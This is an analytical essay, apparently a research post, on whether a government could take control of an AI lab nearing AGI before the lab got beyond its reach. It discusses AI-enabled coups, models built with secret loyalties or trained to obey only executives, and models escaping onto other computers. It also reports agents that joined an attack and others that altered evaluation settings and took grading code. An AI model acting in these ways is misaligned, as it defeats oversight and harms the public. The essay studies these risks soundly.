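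To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic agreed in June to let officials test certain models before a broad release. Commitments like this would alert the government to a dangerous model or a new product. They would be much less useful if a lab was quietly pulling ahead with a model it considered safe and did not plan to sell.

### What Altman and Amodei have said

In March 2026, while renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon, Altman wrote that he was terrified of AI companies acting "like they have more power than the government". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) presents this as his general view that elected governments outrank private companies. Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational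 decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology.

Altman's deference to the government has limits. He pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". His deferential remarks were about what the government may do with a product it buys, and he made them when OpenAI wanted its business. They suggest that he would try to avoid a public fight with officials, but they are weak evidence that he would voluntarily give the government control of AGI.

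Amodei has been more openly uneasy about his own position. In November 2025 he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he was still uneasy in September 2026, but suggested joint governance rather than sole government control. He also said "We need to slow down" in an interview that month, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

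Joint governance would give officials much more influence than they have now, but it isn't a state takeover if the company can still refuse them. Amodei took a similar position during the dispute with the Pentagon. Hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, Amodei told CBS News that he was still willing to provide models to every branch of government, but only "under our red lines" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from a copy on Versolexis). He wanted the government as a customer but was ready to lose it over the terms. If he took the same approach to AGI, he would probably tell officials and bargain with them.

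### What the labs have done

Anthropic was fairly open about Mythos, the model it considered too dangerous for general release in April. The Cairo Review notes that the company offered to work with the government on defending against the risks of such models. But a data leak had already revealed Mythos in late March, as Fortune reported, so Anthropic could no longer keep the model secret when it introduced it.

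Anthropic was less accommodating in June. In an interview ABC News published on June 11, Amodei proposed letting the government block unsafe deployments "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). The next day, he resisted officials' requests to withdraw Fable 5, and stopped resisting only when a written order arrived. He may well have been right that they had misjudged the danger. But the leaders of a lab close to AGI could be just as sure that their model was safe, and officials would have even less evidence to contradict them.

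OpenAI published its report on the July break-in at Hugging Face on August 26, at least three weeks after the attack. The company admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR investigated independently that month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The victim was another company, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret.

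A related incident is better evidence of voluntary disclosure because it had no victims outside the company. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*. But California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. After such a lawsuit, a lab's lawyers might reasonably advise it to disclose less about future failures.

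In September, before broadly releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers the most powerful of these abilities at first. The public warning was voluntary and came when few outsiders had used the model, though customers would soon have discovered much of what it could do.

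The clearest case of labs informing the government before the public involves cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Both are moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

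In July, Anthropic had published two less dangerous findings: an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company seems to have gone to officials privately in the later case because attackers might have been able to use what it found.

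According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the two labs coordinated their December statements after a week of confusing warnings. On December 2, the NSA urged faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while another official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply as investors tried to work out what was wrong. Three days later, the White House circulated the companies' statement with one from intelligence director Jay Clayton, who mentioned the companies' commitments under the September accord. So the labs and the administration already have a working channel for secret technical findings, which they could use again.

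### Reporting a flaw and reporting a lead

A lab has little to lose by reporting a flaw in cryptography, because officials can tell people to switch to safer standards without taking anything from the company. The lab relies on the same cryptography as everyone else, so it benefits from a quick repair, and it would face terrible publicity if it kept quiet and criminals found the flaw. Each lab might also have worried that its rival would report first.

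Reporting a lasting lead in AI is quite different from reporting an acute danger, because the lab would be telling officials that it had something they might want to take and that its advantage was growing. A new technical standard would not solve the problem, so officials might well ask for control. There might also be no obvious time to tell them, since each model could be only somewhat better than the last. The December case is therefore good evidence that labs report acute dangers, but much weaker evidence that a lab would report a lead.

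Labs' disclosures about the speed of their own research are more relevant. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and told investors in November that it had met its own acceleration threshold. But it redacted most of METR's best evidence, and its public risk report in August was less alarming than the private version. OpenAI published the break in its pretraining record nine months after it happened. Officials may have received more than the public did. On the public evidence, labs disclose their acceleration late and in part, especially when they have something to gain or a duty to investors.

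A lab in the lead would probably tell officials something, particularly if it met a danger it could not handle alone, and then bargain to stay in charge. It seems much less likely to offer them the final say. The fourth premise is therefore probably true as stated, but the government might still know something before it was too late. A report about one dangerous finding also reveals something about the lab's lead. Officials who heard that unreleased models could find new flaws in the internet's cryptography learned how capable those models were, whether or not the labs meant to tell them.

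### How officials might find out anyway

Employees are the most promising alternative source because they know the most. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few months after leaving OpenAI, having concluded that no company could build such AI safely, according to a Twin Cities PBS broadcast. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills for the November article on unreleased models. But a worried employee may give officials an alarming story without the test results to support it, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet.

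Leaks can reveal that a model exists, as the Mythos leak did, but they don't necessarily show how it is changing the lab's research. That leak also came shortly before the announcement, so it gave officials little extra time. A lab that expected a takeover would guard its best model more carefully than one preparing a launch.

Investors have mixed incentives. Amazon reported the Fable jailbreak despite its large stake in Anthropic, which shows that an investor may go to officials even when doing so could hurt its investment. But an investor who expected the news to lead to expropriation would have much less reason to pass it on. A stock market listing can also help officials. Bostrom notes that it brings disclosure requirements, closer scrutiny and whistleblower protections, which are some of the reasons AI companies had preferred to stay private.

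OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 also requires it to publish annual reports on its progress toward its mission, which could help state attorneys general judge whether it is keeping its promises. In September 2026, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) found that much of the relevant information was still not public. Annual reports would also be too infrequent for a warning period of nine months.

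Cloud providers might notice a sudden change in a lab's use of computing power, but they could hesitate to report on a customer that pays them billions of dollars. Google DeepMind's parent company runs its own data centers, so there may be no independent provider to notice such a change at that lab.

Together, these sources could make discovery likely enough to change a lab's decision, as in the last row of the worked example. They are less likely to speed up recognition much, because officials would still have to piece together rumors and figures on computing power that the lab could explain away. Employees may also become a less reliable source as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people would need to know how far the lab had got.

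## Whether decisive capability would put a lab beyond the state's reach

Even if officials find out late, they can still send people to the lab's offices and data centers. The fifth premise of the timing objection is that this would no longer work once the lab had decisive capability. That is true by definition, but it is far from clear that a company could reach that point inside a country whose government wanted to stop it. Something short of decisive capability might protect the company just as well.

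### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Premise 5 draws heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its fifth chapter considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to dictate the future, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A lab that only wanted to avoid a government takeover would need less, because it would have to hold off one government rather than dominate them all. However, the lab would be within physical reach of that government's police.

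KatjaGrace (2014) summarizes the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide for an online reading group. Leaders of past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. If AI progress accelerates, a lead that short could matter more, because a project slightly behind may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. KatjaGrace adds that a very capable AI does not automatically give anyone a strategic advantage. If many companies and governments run copies of the same model, none has an edge over the others, so a lab that sells its best model loses part of its lead.

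Bostrom also expected governments to get involved. In a passage quoted in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023), he wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. Once many prestigious scientists thought it was near, the agencies would probably start monitoring the field, and the government could "promptly" nationalize any project that made enough progress. He thought that a few well-funded projects would be easy to watch, but that small ones could hide because AI research needed only a personal computer.

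*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes the leading projects visible and open to interference, though this could change. So officials can find the labs more easily than Bostrom feared, but they might still not act promptly. Carrigan calls the passage politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology companies are not already bound up with the national security system. By 2026 they clearly were bound up with it, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos shows.

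### What could block a takeover without defeating the state

A lab much too weak to defeat a government might still be safe from a takeover if the government doesn't know what the lab has, or depends on the lab too much to coerce it. The government might also seize the lab and find that only the lab's own staff and models can run the system.

Officials who don't know that a lab has AGI won't act against it, but they can start as soon as they find out. Whether the lab ends up beyond the state's reach therefore depends on how much it can build before then. If officials suspected that a lab could retaliate but couldn't confirm it, they might hesitate to test that suspicion, and a lab with no such ability could bluff.

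Dependence could last much longer. Suppose the armed forces plan operations with one lab's models, banks use them to stop fraud, and hospitals need the lab's agents to keep their software working. Closing the lab would hurt the country at once, while the danger from leaving it open would be uncertain. Forethought expects a leading company to try to make the government overreliant on its services and to warn of severe economic damage if anyone disrupts them.

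In early 2026 the Pentagon still depended fairly little on any one lab, since it could replace Anthropic with OpenAI. That would have been much harder if every other lab had been two years behind Anthropic.

Whoever controls a lab needs the cooperation of its staff, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. Aschenbrenner remarks in Situational Awareness that the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. Officials who took over a lab would also have legal authority, and they could stop staff from taking the model elsewhere, but they could not easily make unwilling researchers do good work.

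As AI does more of the research, officials would depend less on a lab's researchers and more on its models, so they would need the models to obey them. A lab could train its best model to take instructions only from its executives, and officials without their own experts might not be able to retrain it or tell whether retraining had worked.

A government that lacked the expertise to run a lab could still close it. If officials depended on the lab's services, though, they could more easily accept new managers than a closure. A government that both lacked the expertise and depended on the lab might be unable to take it over or shut it down.

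### The case that a lab could escape

People trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and a coup fails if enough soldiers and civil servants refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It describes three dangers: leaders might command an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone might build secret loyalties into models that others then rely on, or a few people might have sole access to capabilities useful in a coup.

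The paper warns about heads of state and generals as well as company executives. The most important danger from a lab may be secret loyalties in its models, because the lab would not need an army of its own. If the military and the civil service adopted those models, the government itself would be installing systems that answered to the company.

Aschenbrenner's remark that chief executives might be able to overthrow the US government rests on a similar view of AI labor. He adds that the labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could also go rogue unnoticed. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his series, he argues that a decisive military advantage would require "no godlike advances", because rapidly multiplying robot factories and vast numbers of AI scientists would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". But he was writing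 about rival countries. A company would need the factories too, and the government would probably notice it building weapons factories over a few years.

A lab might not have to beat the whole state alone. Commenters under KatjaGrace's post argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Skeptics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and could advise one human faction against another. A company with friends in Congress, the cabinet or the army might likewise prevent a government takeover without fighting.

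*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that models like Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption, and that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it chose its moment well. But it also predicts that other labs, and eventually open models, will quickly match these abilities. That would spread the danger and leave any one lab with less of an advantage over the government.

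### Could a company outgrow the world?

A company could also become too powerful to control by growing very rich. Forethought mainly considers whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world after AGI, but it discusses a single company in an appendix. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, making rapid progress, and protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favorable rules. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality.

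To produce half of the world's output, the company would need machines, factories and other physical capital as well as cognitive labor. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth of physical capital. Forethought generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If that capital could build more of itself and double every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time, more than the rest of the world has.

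Forethought doubts that capital could double so fast immediately after AGI, and estimates a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's economy didn't grow. To reach $400 trillion within a two-year lead, a company would need to double its capital slightly faster than once every three months. In a later note, Forethought considered the scenario more likely than before, because a company might have far more capable AI by the time it started building, but it still judges the scenario plausible but unlikely.

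The biggest obstacle may be political. Forethought acknowledges that the company would have to do all this without government intervention, even though officials would have very strong national security reasons to stop it from acquiring so much industrial power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter was more optimistic about the leader's chances, because secrets would leak less once AI did all the research and no human knew them. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone, but only if other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. A company is in a weaker position than a small nation, because its own government can reach it without an invasion.

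The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason for doubt in a contribution to KatjaGrace's post. He argued that small groups rarely keep a new technology to themselves, because they gain more by selling it to everyone, and that larger groups then overtake them. A team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Labs have become much richer since 2014, so that figure is out of date. By the same arithmetic, a lab with $50 billion would only have to become 200 times more productive, which is still a lot but no longer absurd.

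One reader objected that a project would not need half the world economy if it could match the world's armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in equipment and people. He thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's without serious consequences. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might end up with 90% before anyone had prepared for it.

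### The state's physical hold on a lab

A frontier lab needs large buildings, chips, electricity, money and people, and most of these are within reach of one government. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, used 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company can't hide such a site or move it quickly, and no AI running there, however intelligent, can keep running there if the site loses power.

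Beyond its hold on the data centers, the state can freeze a lab's bank accounts, stop deliveries of new chips and arrest its executives. A lab could try to prepare by spreading copies of its model and some of its computing power across other countries. A copy takes up little space, but running it at the scale needed to do research or defend the company takes far more hardware, which would also be in some country's territory. Foreign governments might refuse to hand over that hardware, but they would have their own reasons to control it.

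Some governments have more control over their labs than others. China has jurisdiction over its leading labs' staff and much of their computing power. Britain could send police to Google DeepMind's London offices, but most of the parent company's data centers are in other countries, so British officials could disrupt the lab's work without gaining control of it.

Historically, private military strength has not put companies beyond the state's reach. In 1803, the East India Company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament had already placed the company under a government board in 1784, and in 1858 it took over the company's rule in India. The army could not protect the company from Parliament, because the company's directors, shareholders and legal charter were all in London. The directors also did not want to fight their own country, which might not be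 true of executives planning a coup.

Building a decisive weapon does not necessarily make its builders powerful. In 1945 a small group of scientists knew how to make atomic bombs, but the Army had custody of them. KatjaGrace writes that the United States might have dominated the world with the bombs, but that any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so. The step from superior AI to decisive power is uncertain even for governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists it as a separate challenge for a national project, which would have an army and a treasury behind it from the start.

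Seth Herd thinks a lab could escape a fully motivated government with jurisdiction over the place where its leaders and staff worked only if AI improved very quickly. He thinks claiming to comply while hiding progress would be a dead-end strategy for a company. His argument is convincing about the government's power to use physical force, but it depends heavily on the government being fully motivated. A government that is divided, dependent or unsure what it faces may never use that power.

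### What the hacking tests of 2026 show

Hacking is the ability most likely to give a lab power over others without needing factories, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested AI models for it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

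AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

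The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of safeguards makes the result less applicable to ordinary customers, but not to a lab, which can switch off the safeguards on its own model. The lack of defenders matters much more here, because a government under attack would have people trying to detect the intruder, cut it off and restore the damaged systems.

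Models also do less well against some real products than in simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, with tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". Some targets are therefore beyond GPT-6 Astra's abilities, and these may well include a government's best-protected systems.

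OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability describes something closer to a national threat. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra did well enough in OpenAI's preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out this level. A model at this level could do enormous damage in hostile hands, but damaging a state's computers is much easier than stopping the state from acting. Officials could still take over a lab using a paper order, radios and soldiers.

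A lab might deter the state by threatening damage, much as a weak country with a few nuclear weapons can deter a strong one. This would be the most plausible way for a company without factories or an army to resist. But its leaders would have to threaten their own country openly while living in it, and their staff would have to go along with them or be unable to stop them. The leaders would also have to expect the threat to survive the first raid on their data centers.

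The government would have its own advanced AI for defense. Britain's cyber agency responded to the December result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. How well a government could defend itself depends largely on the lab's lead. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps. Still, a two-year lead would be more than twice as long as the 10-month gap. However, AISI's figures compare only models it could test, and a lab's unreleased model could be further ahead.

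No lab appears close to defeating a major state by December 2026, but the gap in hacking ability could shrink quickly. Models went from occasional success on a weak network to complete success on a hardened one in only eight months. A model that can hack well might deter officials long before a lab has any physical force.

### Four cases

If a lab already has AGI and its executives intend to refuse an order, how well a government takeover would work depends mainly on what the government knows and on the lab's lead, meaning the time until another lab has an equally capable model. The lead matters because the government could ask that other lab for help.

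| Lab's lead | The government knows | The government doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | A takeover works | A takeover works once officials find out, unless AI improves extremely fast |
| Two years | A takeover works early on but gets harder as dependence grows | A takeover may fail, though a shutdown might still work |

If a lab led its rivals by a few weeks, a government that knew about the lead would be in a strong position. It could use its existing powers to act within days, before the lab had time to build factories or make the country dependent on its new model. If officials seized the model, they could use a rival's nearly equal one to examine it and to replace the services they had interrupted.

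Officials who took over one lab would not prevent the spread of AGI, because its rival would have it within weeks. To control AGI, they would have to take over or stop every lab near the frontier, including some in other countries. The takeover also would not make the AI safe. OpenAI's agents ran unauthorized commands on the company's own research computers in July, and if a lab had lost control of its model, the officials who replaced its managers would have the same problem.

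If the government didn't know a lab had reached AGI, a lead of a few weeks would probably run out before officials heard. They would then discover two labs with AGI, both still within reach of the police. Herd's fast takeoff is the main exception. If research ran at ten times the old pace, a six-week lead would bring more than a year's worth of progress. By the time officials arrived, the lab might have superhuman hackers and strategists, although it would have had only six weeks to build anything physical.

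In the six weeks before a takeover, spies might steal the model, the company might send copies abroad, or the AI might escape onto other computers. If any of these happened, the takeover could not undo it. The government would control the lab but not every copy of the model, so even a quick takeover would achieve little.

A government that knew about a two-year lead would have plenty of time to act. At Forethought's estimated growth rate, a company that began with $1 trillion of physical capital would have $4 trillion after two years, about 1% of what the rest of the world has today. Its factories would be large, visible and easy to occupy. In the first months, the government could take over the company about as easily as if the lead were short, and would gain much more by doing so because no rival would be about to catch up.

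Delay would be the main danger. Officials who knew that one company had the best AI by far would want to use it, and each ministry that adopted it would have more reason to oppose a confrontation. After two years, the government might have the legal power and the soldiers to take over the lab but be unable to go a week without its services. This is Kokotajlo's point of no return, and a government could pass it even if it fully understood what the lab had. If the government did take over, it would control a system with no equal elsewhere. That would stop a coup by the company's executives but make one by a president or a general easier, which Davidson and his co-authors consider just as serious.

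Premise 5 is most plausible when a lab has a two-year lead and the government doesn't know. This is the least likely case, because the secret would be hard to keep, as the Mythos leak suggests. The more a lab used its AI to gain money, factories or influence, the more evidence it would create. For the secret to last, officials who knew about the data centers and the revenue would have to spend two years misunderstanding what the AI could do.

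If that happened, the lab could gain power without building anything suspicious, just by selling weaker models to the government. Officials might be using those models to write intelligence reports and check their networks, and might even use them to plan the takeover of the lab. Soldiers could still occupy the data centers and cut the power, so a shutdown might work. Gaining control of the system would be much harder, because officials could not tell whether it obeyed them, and they might have to switch off much of the government's own software before they knew which parts they could trust.

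## How the timing problem changes the odds of nationalization

One way to estimate the chance that the US government will control AGI is to count how often it has controlled important inventions before. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways collected cases from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. Of 27.5 cases, the government controlled the equivalent of 7.7, or 28%. The fractions arise because several organizations shared some of the work.

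In this count, the government controlled an invention if, just before the first success, it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. A joint project with companies or other countries could qualify, but regulating a private developer could not. By that standard, the government did not control Anthropic's models even in June 2026, when it forced two of them off the market.

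| Group of inventions | Cases | Share under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% |

AGI will probably be expensive, and rivalry with China could turn into a cold war, so the higher rates look more relevant. But those rates come from very few cases. The government controlled three of the eight expensive inventions, so one more or one fewer would have made the rate 50% or 25%. Giving the expensive cases triple weight raises the overall rate only to 31%.

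One critic also disputed the scoring. The airplane counts as entirely private because the Wright brothers had no government ties, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during World War II. The sequencing of the human genome also counts as private, although the US government started, largely funded and directed the project. By the same logic, the critic argued, AI would already count as private, since the inventors of neural networks had little government help. The reply was that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will matter most, so scoring a mixture of early and late stages is reasonable.

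The airplane shows why the rate can't settle the timing question, even if that may be a fair defense of the average. The government had no influence over the first aircraft but great influence over aircraft makers forty years later. It could safely wait because no aircraft maker could defy it. The data also don't record when officials first wanted control of an invention or how long they took to get it. An invention scores zero whether the government never wanted control or wanted it but acted too late. Lowering the 28% rate to account for slow officials therefore partly counts the same delay twice.

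Other sets of historical cases give very different rates. For a forecasting workshop in 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 35 American innovations into five groups. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, finds that government-led projects produced 23% of historic AI systems, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 78% of megaprojects. Weighting all five groups equally gives a 59% chance that such a project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. History supports almost any starting estimate between a quarter and three quarters.

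### A model with invented numbers

A forecaster can isolate the effect of timing by estimating separately whether the government will want control and whether it will act fast enough to get it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the warning lasts 3 months, a 35% chance that it lasts 12 months and a 40% chance that it lasts 36 months. The 36-month warning matches the medium warning described earlier. The shorter ones allow for officials who ignore the first evidence. If they do nothing for the first six months of a nine-month warning, only three months remain. A ten-year warning doesn't need its own probability because it would give the same results as a 36-month one.

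Suppose also that the government needs 1 month to block a release, 9 months to put supervisors in a lab and 24 months to get a state project running. These figures are roughly based on the June shutdown and the record of earlier institutions. They are optimistic because they include little time for the government to recognize AGI's stakes.

The last input is the chance that the government ever wants each measure, even if too late. Multiplying that by the chance of being in time gives the chance of timely control.

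| Measure | Response time | Warnings that are long enough | Chance of being in time | Chance that the government wants it | Chance of timely control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a release | 1 month | 3, 12 and 36 months | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Supervise a lab | 9 months | 12 and 36 months | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Run a state project | 24 months | 36 months | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Government slowness doesn't reduce the chance of blocking a release in time, because blocking takes a month and every warning period is at least that long. Slowness does lower the chance of timely supervision by 15 percentage points and the chance of a timely state project by 18 points, or more than half. The 80% in the top row is for the least valuable result, since a lab can still use its best model internally when its release is blocked.

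Small changes in the inputs can shift the results abruptly. If the middle warning lasted 8 months instead of 12, a supervisor that took 9 months would miss it, and the chance of timely supervision would drop from 45% to 24%. If officials took over a lab's own buildings and got a state project running in 11 months, the project's chance of being ready in time would rise from 12% to 22.5%. Shortening the project from 24 months to 13 would not raise that chance, because it would still miss the 12-month deadline. A model with a continuous range of warning times would not have these jumps, but preparation would still help most when it got a response ready just before a likely deadline.

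### Why will and warning are linked

Multiplying the chance that the government wants a measure by the chance that it has time to carry it out is correct only if the two are independent. That seems unlikely, because the warning time probably affects whether the government wants the measure. The accurate calculation is to multiply the probability of each warning time by the chance that the government would want the measure in that case, then add the results for the warning times that are long enough.

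Only the 36-month warning, which has a 40% chance, is long enough for a state project. Suppose the government has a 60% chance of wanting a project if the warning lasts 3 or 12 months, but only a 10% chance if it lasts 36. The chance of a timely project is then 0.4 × 10%, or 4%. Multiplying the overall chance that the government wants a project (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%) by the 40% chance of being in time would give 16%, which is too high because the government is less likely to want a project when it has enough time. When it does want one, it is too late nine times out of ten.

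| Will if the warning is 3 or 12 months | Will if the warning is 36 months | Average will | Timely project if will and warning were independent | Timely project in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 12% | 24% |

With the pattern reversed, the government is less willing on average to take over, but the chance of a timely project is six times higher. A forecaster who considers only how likely the government is to want a takeover would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

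Officials could easily want a state project most when they have the least time to build one. Rapid progress produces frightening demonstrations, and a sudden advance in China might give officials only a short warning. Five of the 11 participants in the institute's workshop thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build advanced AI if a military adversary developed very advanced capabilities. Slow progress would give officials time to find milder measures that made a state project seem unnecessary. It would also give the labs years to hire lobbyists and become suppliers that agencies did not want to disrupt.

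But political will also takes time to form. After the attacks of September 2001, US leaders took 35 months to decide to create the post of Director of National Intelligence. A longer warning period before AGI would leave time for more incidents, more official reports and at least one presidential election. The government might not notice the warning signs if the period were short. One workshop participant doubted that a tenfold speed-up in research would get the government's attention, and two thought the government would be more likely to nationalize a company after seeing impressive results than during training.

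Much therefore depends on whether rapid progress would be visible. In 2026, the government acted within about two months of learning what Mythos could do to computer networks. But a month after METR published its evidence that research was accelerating, officials had announced no measure aimed at the acceleration. As labs keep more of their best models internal, officials seem increasingly likely to be unprepared and not especially worried if the warning is short. Whether a long warning would make them want a state project is less clear.

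The government's willingness to act can also change how much warning it gets. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could bring forward the growth of computing power used for AI by two years. If the government funded the labs generously but left them the final say, it would have less time to change its mind.

### Tabarrok's reason to expect little will

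The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that the government would want a state project even with plenty of time. As mentioned at the outset, he argues that armies can buy AI as they buy electricity. He regards nuclear weapons as an outlier because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. Rivals can know a great deal about the jet engines and electricity that a B-2 bomber depends on and still be unable to build the bomber without its particular engineers and blueprints.

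Tabarrok thinks AI models are more like electricity than like the bomber. He borrows an example from Aschenbrenner, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software tasks on a test, but a version with added tools and instructions solved 14% to 23%. If a model needs that much extra work to be useful, a military can add its own tools and secret information and guard those, which militaries already know how to do.

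Tabarrok's argument does not need the timing objection. It lowers the chance that the government wants a project without changing the chance of being in time. If the government had a 10% chance of wanting a state project regardless of the warning, the chance of a timely project would be 4% and the chance of a late attempt would be 6%. A government that panics too late has the same 4% chance of a timely project but a 36% chance of a late attempt. The more convincing Tabarrok's argument is, the less the timing objection matters, because being slow makes no difference if the government never wants control.

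Tabarrok's case has weakened since 2024, because models now do much more without elaborate additions and Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release before any military had customized it. He was also thinking mainly of secrets that the government wants to keep from foreign rivals. Buying from a private supplier is safe only while the supplier is weaker than the state, so his comparison with electricity would fail for a lab close to decisive capability. His argument still explains well why officials who think AI is merely important would leave the labs alone.

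### Aschenbrenner's political predictions so far

Aschenbrenner predicted when the government would be willing to act, which makes his forecast easier to check than most. He wrote that the government project would be underway "by late 26/27/28". He also predicted in June 2024 that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

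| Prediction | Date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The mood in Washington turns somber | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly right. Mythos alarmed officials, but no agency has publicly concluded that AGI is near |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | By June 2026 | Unproven in public |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of one |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign |
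| The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily | With the project | No. They signed a joint accord but still compete |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | With the project | No |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | By the end of the decade | No |

Only the deadline for the leak has passed, and a successful theft might still be secret. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an assessment of his forecasts, argues that Chinese labs kept up mainly by using published research and reverse engineering. Better security at American labs would not have stopped them.

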